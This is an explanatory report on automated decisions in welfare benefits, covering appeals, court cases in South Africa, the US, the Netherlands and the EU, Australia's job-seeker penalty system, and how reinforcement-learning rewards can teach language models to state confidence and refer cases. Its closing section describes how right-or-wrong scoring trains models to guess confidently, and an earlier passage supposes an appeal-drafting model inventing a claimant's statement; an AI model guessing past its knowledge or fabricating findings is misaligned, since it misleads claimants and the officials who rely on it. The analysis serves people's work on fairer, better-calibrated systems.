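Fraud detection is harder, because people who know exactly what triggers a flag can avoid it. Stewart would give most people up to 50 test queries per decision, too few to work out how a complex model behaves. For fraud systems, he would allow only licensed representatives to run tests on a claimant's behalf. An agency can reduce the problem by using a risk score only to choose cases for review. It can then keep the triggers confidential and still show Rosa everything that counted against her, because the decision is based on her payslips, not the score. Rosa could not tell why the agency kept choosing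 her, so someone independent would have to check that for her.

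## Appeals and the correction of repeated errors

Rosa has until January 3 to appeal the cut in her SNAP benefit. In many benefits systems, an appeal starts with an internal review, in which another official at the same agency reconsiders the decision. A claimant who loses there can make an external appeal to a tribunal or court.

Some people never appeal, and others drop out at each stage. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined the letter that Services Australia sends to job seekers whose payments it cancels. The letter gave no reason beyond the lack of a "reasonable excuse" and mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. In one of four recorded investigations that the Ombudsman's staff viewed, the officer imposed a penalty without offering a review. Other claimants know their rights but are ill, have lost their papers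 or take the internal reviewer's refusal as final.

### How many appeal and how many win

For the Dutch applications that the risk model selected, claimants filed roughly six objections for every 100 decisions to cut or stop a benefit, and one court appeal for every 11 objections. Just over two-thirds of the objections in the sample of childcare cases succeeded.

The pattern is similar in the UK. By 2020, claimants had appealed about 9% of decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and tribunals had overturned about 5% of all decisions on it. The Department for Work and Pensions changed some of the other appealed decisions before a hearing.

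It would be wrong to conclude that most of the decisions nobody appealed were also mistaken. The two invented agencies in this table have identical appeal statistics:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 50 |
| Appeals | 50 | 50 |
| Successful appeals | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong decisions left standing | 165 | 15 |

Both agencies lose 70% of appeals, but agency A makes four times as many mistakes and leaves 11 times as many uncorrected. People with good evidence are more likely to appeal, which pushes the success rate above the error rate. A claimant may also win with a document the caseworker never had, so the first decision may have been reasonable. But agencies may make the most mistakes in the cases of people least able to appeal, and appeal statistics don't include those people.

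An agency can learn its error rate only by checking decisions whether or not anyone complains. Australia does this at one point in its penalty system for job seekers. Private employment companies report people who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks, and if someone already has several failures on file, Services Australia investigates before imposing a penalty. It investigated 18,170 such reports between April 2022 and July 2024 and overturned 27% after talking to the job seeker, most often because of illness or confusion about the task. The 27% figure covers only people who were already close to a penalty, but it doesn't depend on their willingness to appeal.

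### The rules of an appeal

Five rules largely determine whether an appeal can correct a mistake.

The first is who has to prove what. If the only evidence of a second job is a new-hire match that neither side can explain, Rosa wins if the agency must prove the job exists and loses if she must prove it doesn't. An agency should have to prove any fact it uses to cut or reclaim a benefit, though it can reasonably ask a new applicant to prove their income.

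The agency also has to decide whether to keep paying the original benefit during an appeal. Rosa's cut is $57 a month, which adds up to $171 over a three-month appeal. If the agency keeps paying and she loses, it may struggle to get that money back. If it stops paying and she wins, she has gone three months without the food the money would have bought, and a refund comes too late to help. Continued payment might encourage some hopeless appeals, but the risk of having to repay the money probably deters some good ones too.

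New evidence matters most when the caseworker had little information to base the original decision on. From July to September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 job seekers and found that 51% could not meet the requirements their providers had set. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was information the person had only just disclosed. A reviewer limited to the original file would have missed that information. Reviewers should record whether an appeal succeeded because of new evidence or a mistake in the original decision, since only the mistake is likely to affect other people.

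It is harder to decide whether the reviewer should see the model's output. A reviewer who sees a high risk score first could become suspicious of an honest claimant. But the output may contain the mistake the reviewer needs to find, as in Rosa's case, where the caseworker asked the policy assistant about her pay without mentioning her shorter winter hours. As with a first decision, the reviewer could reach a provisional view before opening the output.

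The system that produced the first answer should not decide the appeal. The policy assistant recommended the last 30 days in eight out of ten tries, so asking it the same question again would probably produce the same advice. If it recommended twelve weeks instead, Rosa would win by luck, because the question would still leave out her winter hours.

### South Africa's online-only grant

South Africa handled several of these questions badly in its Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with little or no income. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and often treated the automated result as final. The system checked government databases and applicants' bank accounts, and could count any deposit as income, including a loan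 or money held for someone else. Appeals also had to be made online.

Suppose a woman with no income receives R1,000 to pay for her brother's bus ticket. The bank record is accurate, but the conclusion that she has an income is false. If the reviewer on appeal only checks the account again, they will find the same R1,000. She needs someone to hear her explanation and accept her brother's message or the ticket as evidence.

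The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, which took the government to court in 2023, put the rate of wrongful exclusion through database errors at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99% (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If 33 of every 100 people who appealed had been wrongly refused, at least 32 of them would have lost their appeals. Rejecting 99% of appeals could be correct, however, if nearly everyone who appealed really had an income.

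The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The fall can't be used to count wrongful refusals, because the rules had also changed and some people may have found work. The government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income threshold and progressively increase the grant. The government appealed, which under South African law normally suspends such an order.

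At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the National Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026). Most of that would presumably come from larger grants and a higher threshold, since letting people explain a deposit costs far less. One judge questioned requiring people too poor to buy a phone to apply online.

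*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people now receive the grant. The government has extended it until March 2028 but says it cannot finish the policy meant to replace it until the court rules. People who were refused the grant because of a misread deposit have therefore waited almost two years since the High Court ruling for the rules to change.

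### When the queue refuses people

A person can also lose a benefit because nobody answers the phone. SNAP applicants in Missouri must complete an interview within 30 days, and they had to call the state themselves to do it. The call centre was so overloaded that some people called ten or twenty times without getting through. Nearly half of all refusals were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview, rather than ineligibility. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge ruled that this violated due process.

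*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) models the queue using data disclosed in that case. In the model, callers wait until someone answers or they hang up, and many who hang up call again. People who get through may have to call back with more documents, and successful applicants rejoin the queue when their benefit comes up for renewal. The model treats calls as a continuous flow, a reasonable approximation for a large call centre. It estimates waiting times, the rate of procedural refusals, and how many calls the system creates through redials and renewals.

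Federal guidance refers to Erlang-A, a standard staffing formula that assumes people who hang up never call back. But someone who needs food assistance has nowhere else to apply and may well call again. Suppose 1,000 new applicants call each day, staff can answer 950 calls, and 80% of those who hang up try again the next day. If nobody called back, 50 callers a day, or 5%, would hang up. With repeat calls, daily volume rises until it settles at 1,200, and 250 callers, or 21%, hang up. In this simplified example, answering 50 more calls a day would eventually clear the queue.

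Missouri estimated that it needed more than 400 staff working only on interviews to answer 80% of calls within two minutes. It had 200 to 300, who also handled other calls. Daw and colleagues find that the state could get the same improvement with fewer new staff if it also shortened calls or made renewals less frequent. This result comes from a model fitted to past data, and Missouri would still have to test it in practice. Shorter calls could also lead to mistakes that cause more calls later.

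Letting applicants choose when to call can help, but only if someone answers. A field experiment in Los Angeles, cited by Daw and colleagues, found that it raised approvals by 6%.

Individual appeals are a poor remedy for this problem. A household that wins gets another chance at an interview but rejoins the same queue. A court can order an agency to remove an unlawful condition from a computer check, but a queue has no single faulty rule to remove. It is also unclear how long a wait must be to break the law. An agency can at least stop denying benefits to people who tried to call, since its phone system can log their attempts.

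### AI on both sides of an appeal

Agencies hope AI can shorten the wait for appeals. In 2024 Nevada signed a $1 million contract for a Google system to help decide unemployment appeals. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the system before its planned launch. A human referee would still hold the hearing. The system would then read the transcript and evidence, look up state law and earlier appeals, and draft a decision to approve, deny or modify the claim. A referee could sign or revise the draft, and the agency would investigate any disagreement.

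Officials expected some decisions to take five minutes to write instead of several hours. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services objected that referees would not save that much time if they reviewed the drafts carefully. A referee who had five minutes to read a 40-page transcript would have less than eight seconds per page. A referee who heard the case may remember it well enough to spot a bad draft, but one who was not at the hearing would have to trust the summary. Investigating every disagreement could help the agency find faults in the tool, but it also gives busy referees another reason to sign the draft unchanged.

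Mistakes at the appeal stage are unusually hard to undo. A Nevada court reviewing the decision cannot replace the referee's findings of fact with its own. If the model invented a statement that the worker had quit and the referee signed a decision containing it, the court might have to accept it as fact. A model that draws on earlier appeals could also repeat an old mistake in new decisions.

Nevada's staff had already reduced the backlog from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000 before the tool's planned launch. To show that the tool improves on their work, the state would need to publish how often referees change its drafts, and how often courts send back decisions drafted with the tool compared with those referees write alone.

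Claimants can also use AI, often to avoid an appeal. Propel, an American company whose app shows people their SNAP balance, estimates that about 200,000 of its 5 million monthly users have a payment interrupted. Many still qualify but have missed a form or forgotten to sign one. A new application restarts a 30-day process, while sending the missing form could restore the money sooner.

Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes two tools that Propel tested. The first, used by about 1,300 people in California, was a series of questions that pointed them to the likely problem. AI wrote the code for this tool but did not answer users directly. The second, used by about 1,000 people nationwide in spring 2025, was a chatbot with a written guide to SNAP problems, and 53% of those offered it used it. Compared with randomly chosen control groups, users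 of both tools got their next payment sooner, and more of them had their benefits restored in the same month.

Guarino, who worked on the tests, calls the gains "modest but meaningful" without giving their size. Propel's staff also stepped in when the chatbot could not help, which would be harder with 200,000 people a month. Even so, this is a promising use of AI because the agency still makes the decision and the advice can identify a specific missing document. The main danger is wrong advice that makes someone miss a deadline, so the tool should show people the deadline from their own notice and tell them how to reach a person.

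### From one successful appeal to everyone affected

Helping people one at a time leaves a shared fault in place. Suppose one of Rosa's colleagues lost part of her SNAP benefit because a caseworker counted a second wage from Harbor Street Foods. She appeals and proves that it is the café's parent company. The agency could restore her benefit and stop there, as Australia's DHS did after the tribunal rulings on Robodebt. Or it could go further:

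1. Record the cause of the mistake, which in this case is a match that lists one job under two names.
2. Search the decision records for other people with the same match. Perhaps 200 people have one, and caseworkers cut the benefits of 12 of them.
3. Pause all cuts and debt recovery based on that match, while continuing to pay benefits.
4. Recalculate the 12 awards and repay the money without asking anyone to apply. If a file doesn't settle the amount, ask only for the missing fact.
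5. Correct the match, then check a sample of new decisions to make sure the correction worked.

Some successful appeals don't call for a search for other people affected by the same error. If the colleague had won because she found a lost payslip, there would be nobody else to look for. If a tribunal gets a decision wrong, the agency should appeal and pause similar cases in the meantime. Carney argues that Australia's reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways to fix individual errors but neglected harm to whole groups.

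### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's penalty system for job seekers, the Targeted Compliance Framework, tests how well such a correction works in practice. People who repeatedly miss compulsory tasks can lose one week's payment, then two, and then have their payment cancelled. After a cancellation they must reapply and wait four weeks. (Amounts below are in Australian dollars.)

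Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose these penalties on people without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) drafted the change without altering the automated process. Its policy staff thought the lawyers understood the automation, while its lawyers thought the policy staff understood the new law. Services Australia asked about the new wording, then accepted that nothing needed to change.

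The system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with 16% of those using the employment service. Quality checks at both agencies missed the problem, and an individual appeal was unlikely to expose it. The letter mentioned only the missing excuse, so a claimant would have argued about the excuse and had no reason to ask whether anyone had considered letting the payment continue.

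DEWR paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, after what the Ombudsman called a significant delay. The system then wrongly cancelled payments to another 45 people under a related rule. DEWR announced the pause in February 2025, when Services Australia was still sending letters that threatened a penalty it no longer imposed. DEWR first contacted the 964 people in June, 11 months after the pause began.

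DEWR searched its files and paid people without making them apply first. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended a total of $936,125 for 651 people, about $1,440 each, or roughly four weeks of benefit. It turned down the other 313, mostly because it thought an official using the new discretion would have cancelled their payments anyway or because it lacked evidence of a loss. Those people could send more information, but only 54 did.

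The Ombudsman considered this unfair because people had to find evidence about events up to three years old to fix the agencies' mistake. DEWR's first letter did not include the date of the cancellation. Paying the other 313 people the average amount would have cost about $450,000, which seems reasonable for ending the dispute, even if some of them would have lost their payments under a lawful process.

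The case for paying everyone is weaker for the much larger groups whose cancellations DEWR is now reviewing. Economic Justice Australia, a network of community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). At $1,440 each, automatic payments would cost about $446 million. Many of these people had four weeks to get back in touch with their provider, but an IT fault cancelled their payments before that time was up. Only some of them would have responded in the time they had left.

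In October 2026, DEWR began inviting likely victims, in batches, to apply for compensation. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* explains that a written statement will usually be enough to claim the missing benefit, while people claiming more than $250 for other losses need evidence. This is easier than the first group's process, but people still have to open an email, trust that it is genuine and fill in a form. DEWR could instead use its own records to calculate how many days early each cancellation came, pay for those days automatically, and take applications for anything further.

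On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancellations for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks and suspensions for people who refuse work. It expects the remaining paused penalties, including cancellations for repeated failures, to resume in early 2027. The government has set aside $44 million, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). But the safeguards for automated decisions that Parliament required in 2022 were still in draft when the penalties resumed in October.

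Welfare groups want the whole framework abolished. They say callers to the department's help line routinely wait more than three hours, which is a serious problem when a missed contact can end a payment. DEWR says it resumes penalties only once it is satisfied that they will operate lawfully. Outsiders could test this if DEWR published how often officials decide against a cancellation. If officials almost never do, the change from "must" to "may" will have made little difference to job seekers.

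## What the law requires

Claimants in other countries can rely on more complete law than Australia's job seekers can. But much of that law distinguishes decisions a computer makes from decisions a person makes with a computer's help, and benefits agencies' decisions often fall between the two.

### Human involvement

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies and public bodies use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A decision to stop someone's benefit clearly has such an effect. Article 22, as quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises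 the decision and protects the person's rights.

When an automated decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a way to contest the decision. Benefits agencies will usually rely instead on a law that authorises the automation. That law has to provide the safeguards, so a claimant's protection can vary from country to country.

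An agency can also avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

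By the same reasoning, a risk score could count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. But SCHUFA involved two separate companies, and the court did not say how much reliance makes a score the decision. A system that hides the score from reviewers, as the UK's advances model does, would be harder to challenge on this ground.

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. They allow fully automated significant decisions, subject to safeguards, where the old rules generally banned them, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An agency that makes such a decision must tell the person, let them make representations and contest the result, and offer meaningful human intervention. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms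 take effect* notes that ministers can vary these safeguards by regulation. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which many disability claims involve.

The UK safeguards do not apply to a decision if a person was meaningfully involved in it. In draft guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says the person must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it. According to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, rubber-stamping is not enough. A statutory code of practice was due later in 2026.

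The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, regardless of who makes the final decision. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override it. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

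Some tools fall outside these duties. The Act exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. A tool that looks up policy for caseworkers might be exempt, but one that gives each claimant a risk score would not be. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt used a fixed rule, dividing annual income by 26, so the Act would probably not have covered it.

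Agencies do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that control access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Systems already in use may have longer, because the 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

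Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, covers fixed rules as well as AI, and tools that assist with decisions as well as those that make them. Before using a system, a federal department answers a questionnaire about its effects on people's rights, health and income, and how easily those effects could be reversed. The score sets the safeguards:

| Level | Score | Expected effect | Who makes the final decision |
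|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 25% | Little or none | The system can |
| II | 26 to 50% | Moderate and short-lived | The system can |
| III | 51 to 75% | High and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76 to 100% | Very high and irreversible | A person |

The requirements for explanations and outside review also get stricter at higher levels. This directs effort to the systems that can do the most harm, but a department fills in the questionnaire itself and deducts 15% from the system's score if enough safeguards are in place. A system that scores 55% would then drop from level III to level II, where no person has to make the decision. The directive is also an internal federal policy, so it does not bind the provinces, which run most social assistance.

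### Reasons that a claimant can check

The Court of Justice ruled on explanations of automated decisions in February 2025, after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how it worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her the score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

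An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought the woman who was scored needed much more: the data used about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was accurate.

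The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the "procedure and principles" it applied so that people can understand which of their data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The company does not have to disclose the algorithm. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing rights. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision.

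The court also suggested that it could be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and Freiesleben and colleagues proved that such an explanation cannot by itself show that a decision was wrong. GDPR's general right to a copy of one's personal data may be more useful for finding a mistake in the file. That right also applies when a person made the decision, whereas the right to an explanation of the model's logic is certain only for decisions covered by Article 22.

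Claimants cannot ask for an explanation if they don't know a system has examined them. This was one of the problems with SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from bodies such as the tax authority, welfare agencies and municipalities. An organisation called the Information Bureau replaced names with codes, compared the records with a list of risk indicators, and restored the names in suspicious cases. One published example of an indicator was a sharp rise in a bank balance within a year. The ministry responsible for welfare then examined the suspicious cases and sent risk reports to the participating bodies.

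In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains the court's reasoning. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state can use new technology to do it. But the state kept the risk model, the algorithm and the ministry's method secret even from the court, arguing that fraudsters could exploit them. The law also did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report about them.

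The court found the law "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion. Nobody outside the government could check which facts justified calling someone a risk, or whether the indicators disadvantaged immigrants and poor people. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which made that check more important.

The court agreed that a risk report significantly affected people, but did not decide whether sending one was an automated decision under Article 22. It could not establish what technology SyRI used, though it saw no sign of deep learning, which the law would have allowed. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI, but van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a court could accept a similar system if the state were more open about it.

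Article 86 of the AI Act will give people harmed by a decision the right to have the agency explain the AI's role and the decision's main elements, even when a person makes the decision. Agencies must also tell people when they use high-risk AI on them. A claimant might argue that Article 86 already applies because it is in a separate chapter from the postponed duties. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are also postponed.

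From 10 December 2026, Australia will require organisations covered by its Privacy Act to list in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that a computer program makes or substantially helps to make. This duty applies even when a human reviews the decision, according to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026). These general disclosures would not tell claimants whether a program had affected their own case. They would still improve on current practice, because at least 23 federal agencies use automated decision-making and only four say so explicitly on their websites, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

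### Records

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and agencies must keep the logs for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be long enough for an ordinary appeal, but it would not have helped the Dutch mother who took nine years to sort out her repayment, or the Australians who were asked under Robodebt about income from several years earlier.

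The Act does not specify in detail what a benefits log must contain. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, it requires a record of the input data that produced a match and of the people who verified it. Benefits claimants need the same information about decisions on their claims.

Canada's directive requires departments to document their systems' decisions and publish the results of the impact questionnaire. In the United States, claimants have a constitutional right to a hearing, but the Supreme Court held that an agency need not produce a full record at the first hearing, as long as the decision-maker states the reasons and evidence for the decision.

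### Hearings and appeals

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that due process requires a hearing before welfare payments are stopped, because someone who depends on them may have nothing to live on while waiting. New York City had let recipients object in writing beforehand, but they could appear in person only after their payments stopped. Under the ruling, recipients must receive timely notice with detailed reasons and be able to present evidence and arguments orally, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. An impartial person must then decide using only the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing.

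These requirements apply no matter how the agency reached its decision. If Connecticut cut Rosa's SNAP benefit because of a new-hire match, she would need the details of the match early enough to respond before her payment fell. She cannot question a database as she could a witness, so a fair hearing would have to let her challenge the record's source and reliability. The Idaho ruling against a hidden budget formula shows that courts will examine such evidence.

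In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court limited *Goldberg* by allowing the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits do not depend on financial need. It told courts to weigh the person's interest, the government's interest (including cost), the risk of a wrong decision, and the value of extra safeguards. A system's error rate is therefore relevant. Michigan's finding that about 93% of its automatic fraud decisions were wrong would be strong evidence for more safeguards, but a claimant can use such a figure only if someone has measured and released it. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection as people already receiving a benefit.

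A right of appeal is worth less if the appeal body has to use the tool that produced the original decision. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) describes this problem in Australia's aged care program and its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which was expected to introduce a similar tool. Reviewers can reassess a person and enter the new answers, but they cannot change the tool's result. In the NDIS, even the external tribunal can only order another assessment. If the original answers were right and the formula was wrong, the person would get the same result.

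Chaney's Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, introduced on 7 September 2026, would require agencies to assess risks first, tell people when decisions are automated and explain those decisions. For high-risk uses, a person would have to be able to override the system. The bill would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgments, create a public register and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit systems, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney's paper counts fixed rules as automation and criticises the government's current AI policy for excluding the kind of software behind Robodebt.

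The bill has not come to a vote. OPAX, which tracks the Australian Parliament, lists no stage after 7 September, when Chaney introduced it and gave the second-reading speech. As a private member's bill, it is unlikely to pass without government support.

On 20 July 2026, the Australian Government promised in its *AI Consumer safety priorities* to "develop a framework to better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies. The Attorney-General will lead the work. The announcement contained no draft rules or timetable, and the government does not appear to have published any since. It had already consulted the public on such a framework between November 2024 and January 2025.

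### Doubt and the human signature

None of these laws explicitly requires an agency to tell a claimant how uncertain a model was.

| Rules | Do they apply if a person signs off? | What the claimant can learn about the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the person relied too heavily on the output | The score and the logic behind it, but not necessarily how often such scores are wrong |
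| UK rules since 2026 | Only if the person's involvement was not meaningful | No specific duty |
| AI Act | Yes | The AI's role in the decision; accuracy figures go to the agency |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Information needed to interpret the output |
| *Goldberg v. Kelly* | Yes | The reasons and evidence for the decision |
| Australia's privacy duty | Yes | Nothing about an individual case |

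Canada comes closest to requiring agencies to explain uncertainty to claimants, since a department could hardly help someone interpret a 30% risk score without mentioning how often claims with that score contain errors. The EU's AI Act requires developers to give agencies accuracy figures and, where appropriate, figures for particular groups, but an agency can comply without passing them on to claimants. A European claimant in Rosa's position might therefore learn that a model had flagged her claim but not that the model performs badly for people with irregular pay.

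A law could fill this gap by requiring agencies to identify in the notice any unresolved fact or disputed reading of a rule, and to give claimants the model's measured error rates on request. Notices would not all need to include a percentage.

When a person signs off on a decision, claimants face more difficulty under Article 22 and the UK rules than under the others, because they may have to show that the person had no real role in it. The agency holds nearly all the evidence about this, such as how long reviewers spent on cases and how often they disagreed with the model.

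A court cannot tell from the agreement rate alone how well caseworkers catch a model's mistakes. Suppose they accept 990 of its 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 99%. If the model made ten mistakes and caseworkers rejected exactly those ten, their review was perfect. If it made 100, they missed at least 90.

Australian laws that authorise automation go further. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), they typically provide that a computer's decision "is taken to be made" by a named official, usually a minister or agency head. This helps a claimant appeal by giving them someone to hold legally responsible, but that official may never have seen the case. When the government announced its July plan, Industry Minister Tim Ayres promised that there would always be "a person and responsibility in the chain of decision making", as quoted in The Nightly's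 *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. Naming an official could satisfy the wording of that promise even if the official never saw the case. To show that people catch mistakes, an agency would have to test its reviewers on cases whose correct answers it already knows, and none of these laws clearly requires that.

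## Training models to state doubt and refer cases

Reviewers would have fewer mistakes to catch if the model itself pointed out the gaps in a case. The policy assistant told Rosa's caseworker to use the last 30 days of pay, without asking whether her hours were about to change. A better answer might have read:

> Rosa's last four weeks of pay average $325, and her last twelve average $270. Three of the last four amounts come from payslips and one from a phone call. Under the income policy, you use the last 30 days unless they do not show what she can expect to earn. I am 95% confident that this is the current rule. You didn't mention whether her hours will change, so you could check the file or ask her. It is unclear whether Harbor Street Foods is a second employer, so I would not count any pay from it yet. You will need to judge which period to use.

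This answer separates facts from inference, cites the rule, requests the missing information and leaves the decision to the caseworker. It gives a percentage only for a claim that someone can check, not for the choice of period. It also treats silence about the second employer as a gap in the evidence, whereas Robodebt and MiDAS treated silence as proof.

### Why models learn to guess

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, referring a question to a person scores no better than getting it wrong. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, so training favors guessing over referral even when the guess is unlikely to be right.

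*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a major reason models state falsehoods confidently. The researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, examined ten popular tests that developers use to compare models and found the same flaw in nine, which marked answers only as right or wrong. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

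Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer −9 and a referral 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores an average of p − 9(1 − p), or 10p − 9. This is higher than the score for a referral only if p is above 0.9.

| Chance of being right | Average score if only right answers count | Average score with the penalty | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | −4 | Refer |
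| 80% | 0.8 | −1 | Refer |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0 | Either |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 | Answer |

For any other threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 80% needs a penalty of 4.

A single penalty does not suit benefits decisions, because some mistakes do more harm than others. With the figures used earlier to decide which claims to review, a model should answer "ineligible" only above 97% confidence and "eligible" only above 85%. These thresholds correspond to penalties of about 32 points for a wrong "ineligible" and 5.7 for a wrong "eligible".

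### Rewarding an honest percentage

A penalty of this kind teaches a model when to answer, but not how to report its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the reward to teach the second skill. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² points, and a wrong answer loses q² points. The squared terms are the error used in the Brier score.

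If a model reports a chance q of being right and the true chance is p, its average loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p, so the model loses least on average when it reports honestly. With a 70% chance of being right, it loses an average of 0.21 points if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

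The loss needs to be squared because otherwise training would reward the model for exaggerating its confidence. If the loss were just the distance between q and the outcome, then when the true chance is 70%, the model would lose 0.42 points on average by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

Without the point for a right answer, a model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, report 0% confidence and lose nothing. With it, an honest model whose answer has probability p of being right earns an average of p − p(1 − p), or p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that adding the point works with the squared error but not with every scoring rule that rewards honesty. Under the logarithmic score, for example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong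 answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

### What training has achieved

Damani and colleagues used their reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

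| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Rewarded for right answers | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Rewarded for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The new reward almost eliminated miscalibration on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar ones it halved the calibration error left by ordinary training, but the remaining 21 points is still far too much for an agency that wants to act on a 90% threshold. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), builds on this reward and also uses the confidence a model outputs during its reasoning.

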